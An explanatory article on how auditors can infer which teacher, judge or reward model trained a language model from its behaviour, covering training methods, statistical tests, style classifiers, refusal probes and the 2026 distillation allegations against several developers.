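# Detecting which judge, teacher or reward model shaped a trained model from its behaviour alone

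## The question, and what an auditor can see

Developers often use other models to train a language model. One may write answers for the new model to copy, another may compare the new model's answers and pick the better one, and another may give each answer a numerical score. A model used in any of these ways is an upstream model, and the model that learns from it is its student. Developers do not always disclose which upstream models they used, and sometimes an upstream model's owner forbids the use. An outsider can still try to identify the upstream models by prompting the finished student and looking for a trace, a measurable feature of its behaviour that comes from an upstream model.

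Consider a hypothetical but ordinary case in which a company releases a chat model. In its technical report, the company mentions half a million "synthetic" training examples, a round of "AI feedback" and a final stage of reinforcement learning, but doesn't name the models it used for any of them. Three models are thought to have been involved. Model A is a commercial assistant whose turns of phrase users think they recognise in the new release. Model B is a cheaper assistant from another company, popular for marking answers in bulk. Model C is a publicly downloadable reward model, which outputs only a score for an answer. An auditor has a suspect model (the new release) and a candidate set (A, B and C), but can't see the training data.

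### How one model shapes another

Imitated text is the most direct route. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer takes a prompt x and an answer y written by a teacher, here perhaps model A, and adjusts the student's weights (the numbers it computes with) so that each token of the answer becomes more probable. Training lowers the quantity

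−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which adds up, token by token, how improbable the student still makes the teacher's answer. Every comma and stock phrase of the teacher's is part of the target. The usual name for this is distillation. In a narrower and older sense, distillation means matching the teacher's whole table of probabilities at every token, but that requires access to the table, and commercial services mostly sell text. The disputes of 2026 mainly concern training on text.

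With preference labels, none of the upstream model's own writing need reach the student. A judge, perhaps model B, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The answers usually come from the student itself or from some other model, so a verdict carries at most one bit of information. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on such verdicts. It keeps a frozen copy of the student from before this stage and lowers

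−log σ( β [ (log p(w) − log p₀(w)) − (log p(l) − log p₀(l)) ] ).

Here w is the winning answer and l is the losing one, while p is the student's current probability and p₀ is the frozen copy's. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets, often near 0.1. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the logarithm of the winner's probability by 2 and lowers the loser's by 3. The bracket becomes 5, β times the bracket is 0.5, σ gives 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. The student has moved towards the kind of answer the judge tends to prefer, even though the judge wrote none of the text used in training.

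Scores work similarly during reinforcement learning. The student writes an answer, a reward model such as C scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. Developers normally add a penalty, again with a strength β, for drifting too far from the starting model. At the theoretical optimum, the student's new probability for an answer would be proportional to the old probability times e^(score/β). With β at 0.5, two answers that began equally likely and differ by one point of score would end up at about 88% and 12%. Real training stops short of the optimum but shifts probabilities in the same direction, re-weighting answers that the student could already give.

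A general language model can also do the scoring if the developer gives it a marking scheme. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that competitors have used Claude in this way. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the tasks attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek include grading against a rubric, which made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". The company's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Zhipu, which trades outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data, and that Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of certain answers.

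A student's teacher and judge can be different companies' models, as in one of the Zhipu allegations. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers built hacking challenges from public vulnerability data, collected solutions from another US company's best model, and then used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. If this is right, an auditor who identifies the teacher of a student trained on the result has learned nothing about the judge. Filtering makes the two roles harder to distinguish, because a judge that decides which of a teacher's answers to keep also influences the student through the text it imitates.

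### Three different questions

"Did this model learn from A?" can mean several things, and a test that settles one of them may be useless for the rest.

The auditor may want to know whether A had any influence at all, which requires comparing the suspect model with models that have no link to A. A control model is a comparable model that the auditor knows or believes to have no connection with A. A reference model is an earlier or untrained relative of the suspect model, such as the version before fine-tuning. If the suspect model resembles A no more than the controls do, the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

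The auditor may instead assume that some upstream model had an influence and ask which candidate it was. A closed-set test assumes that the true upstream model is among the candidates and returns the best match. Given A, B and C, it will always return one of them, even when the developer used a fourth model, D. Guessing would be right a third of the time if the three are equally common, so a reported accuracy of 60% is much further above chance with thirty candidates than with three. An open-set test can return "none of these". Real investigations nearly always need that option because auditors rarely have a complete list of candidates.

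The remaining question is whether one model descends from another's weights. A model descends from A if a developer makes it by downloading A's open weights and training them further, but not if the developer trains a separate model on answers bought from A through a web service. Both models may end up sounding like A. The difference can matter for licences and terms of service, but the two cases are hard to tell apart from behaviour because a match may come from shared ancestry alone.

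### Levels of access

An auditor can use only what the suspect model's developer exposes. At minimum, the auditor can send prompts and read the generated text. Access to the log-likelihood of text the auditor chooses is more useful, because it shows how probable the model makes a passage even if the model would never write it unprompted. Some commercial services return probabilities only for the tokens the model has just generated, or only for the few most likely alternatives, which may not be enough. An auditor with the model's weights has the most access and can compute any log-likelihood. The auditor can also compare the weights directly with those of another open model, which is the natural way to settle whether one model descends from the other.

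Papers use "black-box" for both text-only access and access to log-likelihoods, since neither requires access to the model's internals. A method described as black-box may therefore be impossible to run on a chat service that returns only text.

| Test | What it needs from the suspect model | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Generated text | Generated text from each candidate |
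| Refusals and answers to chosen prompts | Generated text | The same prompts put to candidates and control models |
| Likelihoods against an earlier checkpoint | Log-likelihoods of chosen text | The same from a reference model, and text from each candidate |
| A judge's favouritism | Generated text | Verdicts from each candidate judge |
| Agreement with a reward model | Generated text, or log-likelihoods for a finer measure | Scores from each candidate reward model |

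The right column matters because an auditor can easily include a downloadable reward model like C in the candidate set, but cannot include a private one that never left the developer's servers.

Testing through a web service can also mislead an auditor, because the service may secretly pass requests to another model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, did this with almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days, sending them to Claude and showing customers its replies as Kimi's. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected requests that arrived through outside coding tools. If so, an auditor whose requests were forwarded would have been testing Claude itself and found a very close match with it. Where the weights are public, an auditor can avoid this problem by running the model on their own machine.

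### Some statistical vocabulary

The log-likelihood of a passage is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. Suppose the suspect model gives the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25, each given the tokens before it. The product is 0.04, and its natural logarithm is −3.2. If the reference model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the logarithm is −4.6. The difference of 1.4 means that the passage is four times as probable under the suspect model. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole page is too small to handle, but its logarithm is an ordinary negative number, found by adding the logarithms of the token probabilities. Auditors usually divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens so that long and short passages are comparable.

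A null hypothesis is the default explanation that the auditor tries to rule out. Suppose the auditor writes 20 probes, which are prompts chosen to bring out a trace, and model A has a habitual answer to each. Control models give A's answer half the time. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model has no link with A and so, like the controls, has a probability of one half of giving A's answer on each probe.

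Suppose the suspect model gives A's answer on 15 of the 20 probes. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis holds. Here it is the chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, about 0.021. This is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance, so the auditor would reject the null hypothesis. The probability that A is innocent is a different quantity, which also depends on how plausible the suspicion was beforehand and whether the controls were good. The calculation also assumes that the 20 probes are independent, whereas 20 rewordings of one question would be closer to a single toss.

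Testing several candidates calls for a correction. If A, B and C are each tested at the 0.05 level and none of them shaped the model, the chance that at least one appears to have done so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of candidates. With three candidates, the threshold becomes 0.0167, so 15 matches out of 20 no longer suffice, but 16 do (p = 0.006). With ten candidates, the threshold drops to 0.005, and 16 matches are not enough either. An auditor with a longer list of candidates therefore needs more probes.

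### The allegations of 2026

Disputes over undisclosed teachers became a government concern during 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. In September, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven developers and reported much larger numbers, attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July. Not every exchange is a training example. Most of the roughly three million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected.

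The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It also links specific student models to data from specific upstream models. For example, it links Moonshot's Kimi-K2 to GPT-4o data and Kimi-K3 to Claude Fable 5 data.

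NSA, CISA and FBI include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September. DeepSeek did issue later updates under the old names, and the agencies may have meant those, but the printed dates still cannot all be right. Comparing release dates is an easy and sensible first check on any candidate set, because a model cannot have taught a student whose training ended before the model existed.

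China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that US companies follow too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Calling the practice common does not deny that the copying took place. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered Anthropic's accusation in June. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers outside the firms and the government saw no evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was distilled as claimed. OpenAI nevertheless accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of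 distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Providers have meanwhile tried to stop developers from harvesting their models' outputs to train other models. Anthropic's post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99 percent. The safeguards restrict access to the reasoning Claude writes out before its answer, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). They can't affect text that developers have already collected or student models already trained on it.

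Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners, rather than a behavioural test. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Such records are strong evidence of who sent which requests. They can also reveal that Claude was used for grading, which a test of writing style could easily miss because grading leaves none of Claude's own sentences in the student.

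Account records alone cannot show that a given answer was used to train a given released model. Anthropic says that Alibaba's harvest helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but any such training happened on Alibaba's computers, where account records don't reach. Outsiders cannot check the records either, because the accuser holds them. The records are also less informative when the text changes hands. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so the accounts that produced those conversations belonged to somebody else. Behavioural evidence cannot identify who opened an account or whether anyone broke a contract, but it concerns the finished model itself, however the text reached the developer. Anyone with sufficient access can test a provider's suspicion about a named model and repeat the result.

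## Identifying a teacher from writing style

A test of writing style can identify only a teacher, so the auditor removes the reward model C from the candidates. Model B may only have picked winners, but it can also write answers, so the auditor keeps it as a possible teacher and adds a third assistant, D.

### The procedure

The auditor gives the same few thousand prompts to A, B and D. The auditor then trains a classifier, a program that takes in a text and returns the name of one candidate, on most of the answers and measures its accuracy on the rest. The prompts have to match because if A's answers were about cooking and B's about law, the classifier could separate them by topic without picking up anything about style. The auditor then gives the prompts to the suspect model, runs the classifier on its answers and records the share assigned to each candidate, perhaps 50% to A, 30% to B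 and 20% to D.

Those shares mean little by themselves, because even a model with no link to any candidate will resemble one more than the others. The auditor runs the same classifier on control models and, if possible, on a reference model. The evidence for A is how far the suspect's share for A exceeds the share for A in these other models.

### What the classifier measures

The simplest feature is how often each word occurs, ignoring order. Auditors often weight the counts by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to a word that is frequent in one text and rare in the rest. Counting short word sequences, called n-grams, captures a little of the order. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ranked single words and two-word sequences by how well they separated five chatbots. The words and phrases "certainly", "such as" and "overall" pointed to ChatGPT, while "according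 to" and "based on" pointed to Claude.

A part-of-speech template is a sequence of grammatical labels without the words they describe. The sentence "The film offers a quiet portrait of a family" becomes determiner, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, noun. Any four consecutive labels form a template of length four, so this sentence contains six. One of them is determiner–adjective–noun–preposition, which matches both "a quiet portrait of" and "the sharp rise in", although the two phrases share no words. Templates can therefore detect a habit of sentence construction that carries over from film reviews to economics.

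An auditor can also use a neural network to learn the features. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and the auditor fine-tunes the model until the lists from different candidates are easy to separate. This method captures words, word order, punctuation and content together. It is usually the most accurate method on text similar to its training data, but it is hard to tell which writing habits the result depends on.

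### Recognising a model's own text

Chatbots are easy to tell apart by their answers. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 from each to identify which chatbot wrote them. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing. A simpler classifier that used only weighted counts of one- and two-word sequences reached 85.5%.

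To find out which features of the text carried the signal, they altered the texts in different ways and trained a new classifier each time. Accuracy was still 88.9% after they removed punctuation and formatting and put the words in random order, so most of the signal is in which words a model uses. Shuffling the letters reduced accuracy to 39.1%. Formatting carries a separate signal. When they replaced every word with a placeholder and left only the headings, bullet points, bold type and similar marks, the classifier was right 73.1% of the time.

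Much of the signal survives rewriting. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase chatbots' answers, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in a paragraph. Classifiers then identified the source chatbot with 91.4% accuracy from the paraphrases, 91.8% from the translations and 58.1% from the summaries, so some of the signal must have been in the content of the answers as well as their wording. But these classifiers were trained on text rewritten in the same way. An auditor whose suspect model learned from paraphrased answers won't normally know how the developer paraphrased them, and a classifier trained on the originals may do much worse. *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are* (2026) proposes a method that beats its baseline by up to 27 percentage points on text disguised by paraphrasing or by translation into another language and back, which suggests that these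 disguises can greatly reduce the accuracy of existing classifiers.

Classifiers that identify a model from its writing handle new prompts better than new model versions. When Sun and colleagues trained on four open models' answers to one collection of prompts and tested on their answers to another, accuracy never fell below 88%. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, retrained Sun and colleagues' classifier on text from one early version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. It scored 99.6% on those versions and 95.0% when only the subject and writing instructions changed. Its accuracy fell to 72.0% on three later versions of each family, and to 65.3% when the subject was also new.

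### Why a student is harder to recognise

Those later versions were successors from the same developer, and a student usually resembles its teacher less closely than they resembled their predecessors. The student's developer may have started from a different base model, mixed the teacher's answers with human writing and other models' answers, and removed the teacher's most common openings. The student may also be much smaller, with its own mistakes and repetitions. The classifier learned only to tell the candidates apart, so features of the student's text that didn't come from the teacher can push its prediction towards any of them.

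A student can pick up a habit from teacher A and still be attributed to teacher B. Suppose a classifier relies on a single phrase, which appears in 40% of A's answers and 5% of B's. An answer with the phrase is eight times as probable from A, and an answer without it is about 1.6 times as probable from B (0.95 divided by 0.60). Training on A's text raises the student's use of the phrase from 5% of its answers to 15%. In 100 answers, the 15 with the phrase add 15 × 2.08, or about 31, to the log-likelihood in favour of A, while the 85 without it add 85 × 0.46, or about 39, in favour of B, so the classifier chooses B. It would choose A only if the student used the phrase in more than 18% of its answers. An auditor with access to the reference model would see the rise from 5% to 15% and correctly identify A.

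Training on a teacher's text can strongly affect how a model writes. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two apart with 96.5% accuracy before fine-tuning but only 59.8% afterwards, where guessing gives 50%, so sharing a teacher had removed most of the difference between them. They also trained two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on answers from two different teachers, and a classifier separated the copies with 98.9% accuracy.

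That last figure is easy to misread. A classifier that separates two students, like the one in later work on judges' favouritism, is trained on text from the students themselves. An auditor doesn't have known students of A and B to train on, or at least none built like the suspect, so the auditor must train on the teachers' text and then recognise the student's.

### Naming the teacher of a small student

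In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a model's teacher from its writing style. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on the answers of one of five teachers: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The students learned to summarise, answer questions with reasoning, or follow general instructions.

Comparing a student's text with each candidate teacher's, using shared words and a neural measure of similarity in meaning, barely helped identify the teacher. The average AUC, the chance that a true match scores higher than a false one, was about 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. On one question-answering dataset, the student of Llama 3 8B had a word similarity of 0.54 with its teacher and 0.56 with Llama 3 70B. The weak results may be due to the task itself, since summaries of one article share that article's vocabulary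 whoever writes them. Checking which candidate gave the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable, although a different use of likelihoods, covered later, does beat text similarity.

Part-of-speech templates did better. Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common templates of length four across the teachers, recorded which ones occurred in each example, and trained a simple classifier on the teachers' text. Its accuracies on the students' text are below, where guessing would give 0.20.

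| Dataset | Task | Fine-tuned BERT network | Word sequences (1 to 4 words) | Part-of-speech templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DailyMail | News summaries | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| PubMed | Summaries of medical papers | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Summaries of film reviews | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions with reasoning | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OpenbookQA | Questions with reasoning | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
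| QuaRel | Questions with reasoning | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Alpaca | General instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The templates beat word sequences by two or three points on some datasets and by 13 on CommonsenseQA, but did slightly worse on general instructions, the closest of these tasks to what a chat model does. BERT, the learned network, came last throughout, though it was 91% accurate in Sun and colleagues' experiments on models' own text. A flexible classifier may rely on details of the teachers' text that the students don't pick up.

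The conditions were also favourable, because each student had exactly one teacher, that teacher was always among the five, and Wadhwa and colleagues knew which task the student had learned. They say that further fine-tuning, training by several teachers, or habits shared by all the teachers could hide the signal.

### Allowing for "none of these"

Sun and colleagues showed how misleading a closed-set test can be when the true source is missing. They took six models, trained a classifier on text from five of them and gave it text from the sixth. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Such a match shows that two models write alike, but not whether either learned from the other. When they left out ChatGPT, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data. Phi-4 can't have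 taught ChatGPT, because it came out months after the version of ChatGPT in the experiment.

Ko and colleagues built ATLAS, a test that needs only text from the suspect model and can reject all the candidate teachers. They lightly fine-tuned a separate copy of an open language model for each candidate family, so that one copy predicts GPT's text well, another Claude's and another Gemini's. To classify a text, ATLAS compares the probability each copy assigns to it, after adjusting for the scores that copy typically gives to unrelated models' writing. If no copy assigns the text a higher probability than the original open model does, ATLAS returns "none".

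ATLAS identified the right teacher family for all six publicly available students with known teachers that it was tested on, two for each family. It attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to the true teacher. The two GPT students had different base models, so ATLAS wasn't just recognising the base. It labelled 0.6% to 30.2% of each student's texts "none", compared with 68.2% for Falcon3 and 74.6% for Granite 3.0, two control models with no reported link to the three families.

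This is the best evidence so far that style alone can identify a teacher, though it covers only six students. Ko and colleagues also tested recent models with undisclosed teachers. Claude was the closest family for 93.8% of texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85.2% from Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% from GLM 5.2, while GPT was closest for 90.6% from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ATLAS almost never returned "none" for these models. But both controls date from late 2024, and chat models may have grown more alike since then for reasons other than direct copying, so recent controls would make a fairer comparison.

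### Asking a frontier model who wrote a text

By late 2026 an auditor could try a style test without training anything. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave frontier models one text at a time and had them name the model that wrote it and that model's developer, without a list of candidates or web access. The 2,542 texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models by 11 developers.

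Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, Claude Opus 5.5 for 97.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 97.5%. For texts by the other eight developers' models, Fable 5.2 was right 35.1% of the time, Opus 5.5 19.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 12.0%. Two more detectors, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text, so their answers are of little use. None of the five could reliably name the exact model version. Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

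The errors are the most relevant result for detecting teachers. Fable 5.2 recognised the style of some developers' older models but not that of their newer ones.

| Model (release in 2026) | Texts for which Fable 5.2 named the real developer | Developer it named for most texts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January) | 93.3% | Moonshot |
| Kimi K2.6 (April) | 77.3% | Moonshot |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 0% | Anthropic |
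| GLM-5.3 (August) | 0% | Anthropic |
| Qwen3.6 27B (April) | 89.3% | Alibaba |
| Qwen3.8 Max (September) | 0% | OpenAI |
| MiniMax M3 (June) | 0% | OpenAI |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 5.3% | OpenAI |

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Argon is Google's model, so a bias towards Claude in Anthropic's models doesn't fully explain the result. The result is consistent with the allegations against Moonshot and Zhipu, including the US agencies' statement that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude Fable 5 data. The answers for Grok are also consistent with Elon Musk's testimony that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

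A model can have a recognisable style of its own and still have had a teacher. Anthropic says that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.6 on Claude's answers, yet Fable 5.2 attributed nearly nine in ten texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba. Similarly, Fable 5.2 mostly attributed Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot, while ATLAS, which had no Moonshot option, matched the model with Claude.

Desai and colleagues examined two explanations other than distillation. One is that a detector falls back on a famous name when it doesn't recognise a text, which is quite likely for models released after its training. To check, they measured style independently of the detectors, using the frequencies of the 150 most common words and 16 features such as dashes and sentence length. The closer a model was to Claude rather than GPT on this measure, the more often the detectors named Claude (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would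 be perfect agreement). The detectors also found specific traits of Claude, such as dry wit, far more often in K3 and GLM-5.3 than in earlier Kimi and GLM models. But detectors do sometimes fall back on a known name. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, while citing far fewer of Claude's traits. Desai and colleagues think this fallback explains most of the cases where the detectors attributed open models' texts to Claude.

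The other possibility is that recent models from many developers write in a similar dense, compressed style. Desai and colleagues removed the part of each style feature that six measures of density could predict, then recalculated the distances. K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still closest to a GPT model. But K3's shift towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size, so the common style may account for about half of that shift. The shifts towards GPT hardly changed.

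There is still good evidence that K3 came to write like Claude between April and July 2026, but it doesn't show how this happened. Training on answers collected from Claude would produce that shift, but so might training on web data that contains a lot of Claude's writing.

### How much style comes from chance

Models can also differ in style for incidental reasons, such as the random seed used in training. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained sets of three models on identical data and tested whether a classifier could tell which model wrote a text. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The classifier was right for 55.6% of texts when the models differed in size, and for 46.1% when they differed only in the random seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the training data.

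The order of the training examples alone can make models distinguishable. Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model three times on the same instruction data, changing only the order of the examples. A classifier that used only word frequencies identified the right copy 39.9% of the time, and a neural classifier 40.3%, compared with 33.3% by chance. The effect is weak, and in longer pretraining runs the differences between models shrank as training went on. But with 10,000 test texts, the gap between 40.3% and 33.3% is about 15 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. A significance test would overwhelmingly reject "no difference" even though the three models had the same teacher, data and starting point.

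An auditor with enough text will find a statistically significant difference in style between almost any two models. If a suspect resembles A slightly more than a single control does, the order of its training examples may be the only reason.

### Why more text can strengthen a wrong answer

Collecting more text is a good way to make up for a weak classifier when identifying a model from its own writing. If the classifier attributes 60% of A's texts to A and 20% each to B and D, A will almost certainly have the most votes after a few hundred texts. When identifying a teacher from a student's writing, the errors may favour one wrong teacher, so more text may not help.

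Suppose that A taught the suspect model, but the classifier assigns 45% of its texts to B, 40% to A and 15% to D. If the texts are independent, the probability that B is ahead of A is about 69% after 100 texts and about 96% after 1,000. After 10,000, the expected count is 4,500 for B and 4,000 for A, and a test of whether the two are equally common gives a p-value of around 0.00000006. The auditor would report the wrong teacher with great confidence. More text reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the five-point lean towards B, which comes from the classifier and the student.

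Control models can reveal whether the classifier favours one teacher by default. Suppose the auditor runs it on several models that have no link with candidate teachers A, B or D, and on average it assigns 55% of their texts to B, 20% to A and 25% to D. The classifier evidently tends to assign unfamiliar writing to B. If it assigns 45% of the suspect's texts to B and 40% to A, the share for B is below the control average and the share for A is twice the control average. This suggests that the teacher was A, even though B has the largest share.

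How strongly they do so depends on the spread among the controls. A share of 40% for A stands out if the controls' shares run from 15% to 25%, but hardly does if they run from 5% to 38%. At this point the auditor needs more control models rather than more text. If the suspect has no link with A and is otherwise comparable with the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so with five controls it would come first one time in six by luck. Reaching the 0.05 threshold by rank alone takes 19 controls, or 59 with the Bonferroni correction for three candidates.

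## Comparing refusals and answers to chosen probes

A style classifier works with whatever the suspect model writes. An auditor can learn more from each answer by choosing questions that models respond to differently, such as a request that only some of them refuse.

### The common design

The auditor gives the same probes to the suspect model, candidate A and a set of control models, and sorts the answers into a few categories. Refusal probes need only two categories, helping and declining. The auditor then counts the probes on which the suspect's answer falls in the same category as A's, does the same for each control, and checks whether the suspect's count is unusually higher than the controls' counts.

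Suppose the suspect agrees with A on 170 of 200 refusal probes, or 85%. The controls agree with A on 150 probes on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from that average) of 8. The suspect is 20 probes above that average, so z = 20/8 = 2.5. If the counts for unlinked models follow a normal distribution, an unlinked model would score this high with a probability of about 0.006. If the auditor tested ten candidates and picked A because it was the best match, the Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.06, and the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

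An auditor can easily overstate the evidence by treating each probe as an independent trial with a 75% chance of giving A's answer. The standard deviation is then √(200 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 6.1, which gives z = 3.3 and a p-value of about 0.0005, small enough to survive the correction. This calculation ignores how much unlinked models differ in their resemblance to A. Even the p-value of 0.006 is too low if there are few controls, because it treats the average and spread estimated from them as exact. With ten controls, a t-test that allows for this uncertainty gives about 0.02 before the correction and 0.2 after it.

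Probes that every model answers the same way add no evidence. If 140 of the 200 are like this, removing them lowers every count by 140 and leaves z at 2.5. Replacing them with probes on which the controls disagree can help, as long as the auditor chooses the new ones before seeing the suspect's answers.

An auditor can use borderline requests as probes, such as how to pick a lock, or politically sensitive questions, since a developer's policy or government may shape the answers. The auditor can also ask the suspect model which model it is, in case it gives its teacher's name. Another option is to use rare or constructed prompts, such as strings of random words, where a model's answer depends on accidents of its training.

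### What to compare in a refusal

Models differ in which requests they refuse, the reasons they give and their wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label the responses. Full or partial compliance ranged from 8% of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Models also cited their own rules or a lack of ability. The labels also covered apologies, disapproval of the request and offers of something safer.

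These profiles are repeatable enough to serve as a fingerprint. When Li and colleagues collected new responses from 13 of the models, using partly different prompts, the rate of each feature changed by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

But related models can have quite different profiles. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%. Refusal style also changes over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in at most 4%. An auditor who compares an apologetic suspect only with the current version of A could miss a link to an older version, and using only recent controls could lead them to mistake a habit that was common in 2024 for evidence of A's influence. The candidate versions and the controls should therefore come from the period when the suspect's developer was collecting data.

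### Whether students inherit refusals

A match in refusals is evidence about a teacher only if students learn refusals from their teachers. Students often don't learn them, even when the teacher's habits are very strong.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested this with political censorship. They work for CTGT, a company that promotes its own finance models. They trained a student, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, on financial reasoning from a teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked both models about sensitive events in China and similar events elsewhere. For example, they paired the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine. Without such pairs, a model that is evasive about every famine would look like one that is evasive only about China. Four judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship.

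On 76 pairs about core political topics, the teacher's answers scored 45.45 points higher for China than for the matched events. The student's gap was −1.39, compared with +0.43 before training. On all 152 pairs, which included economic events such as a bank freeze, the teacher's gap was 32.02, while the student's was below 4 both before and after training. CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the idea that such training is safe. But it has published the prompts, scoring instructions and code, and independent work supports the result.

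Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored but that three models from other developers did not treat as unsafe. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of these prompts. The about 800,000 examples used to train them evidently contained few censored answers.

A student model does learn censorship when its training text contains it. Naseh and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The student then censored 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan, and it also censored more prompts on other sensitive topics. With only ten censored answers, the rate was 82%, or 98.5% when all ten used the same refusal sentence. Matching political censorship is therefore some evidence of which model was the teacher, but its absence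 is only weak evidence against a teacher, because the developer may have bought only mathematics and code or filtered the refusals out.

An auditor also shouldn't count only explicit refusals. In 97.3% of the censored cases, R1 gave a stock passage praising China's position instead of declining to answer, so a search for "I cannot" would miss them.

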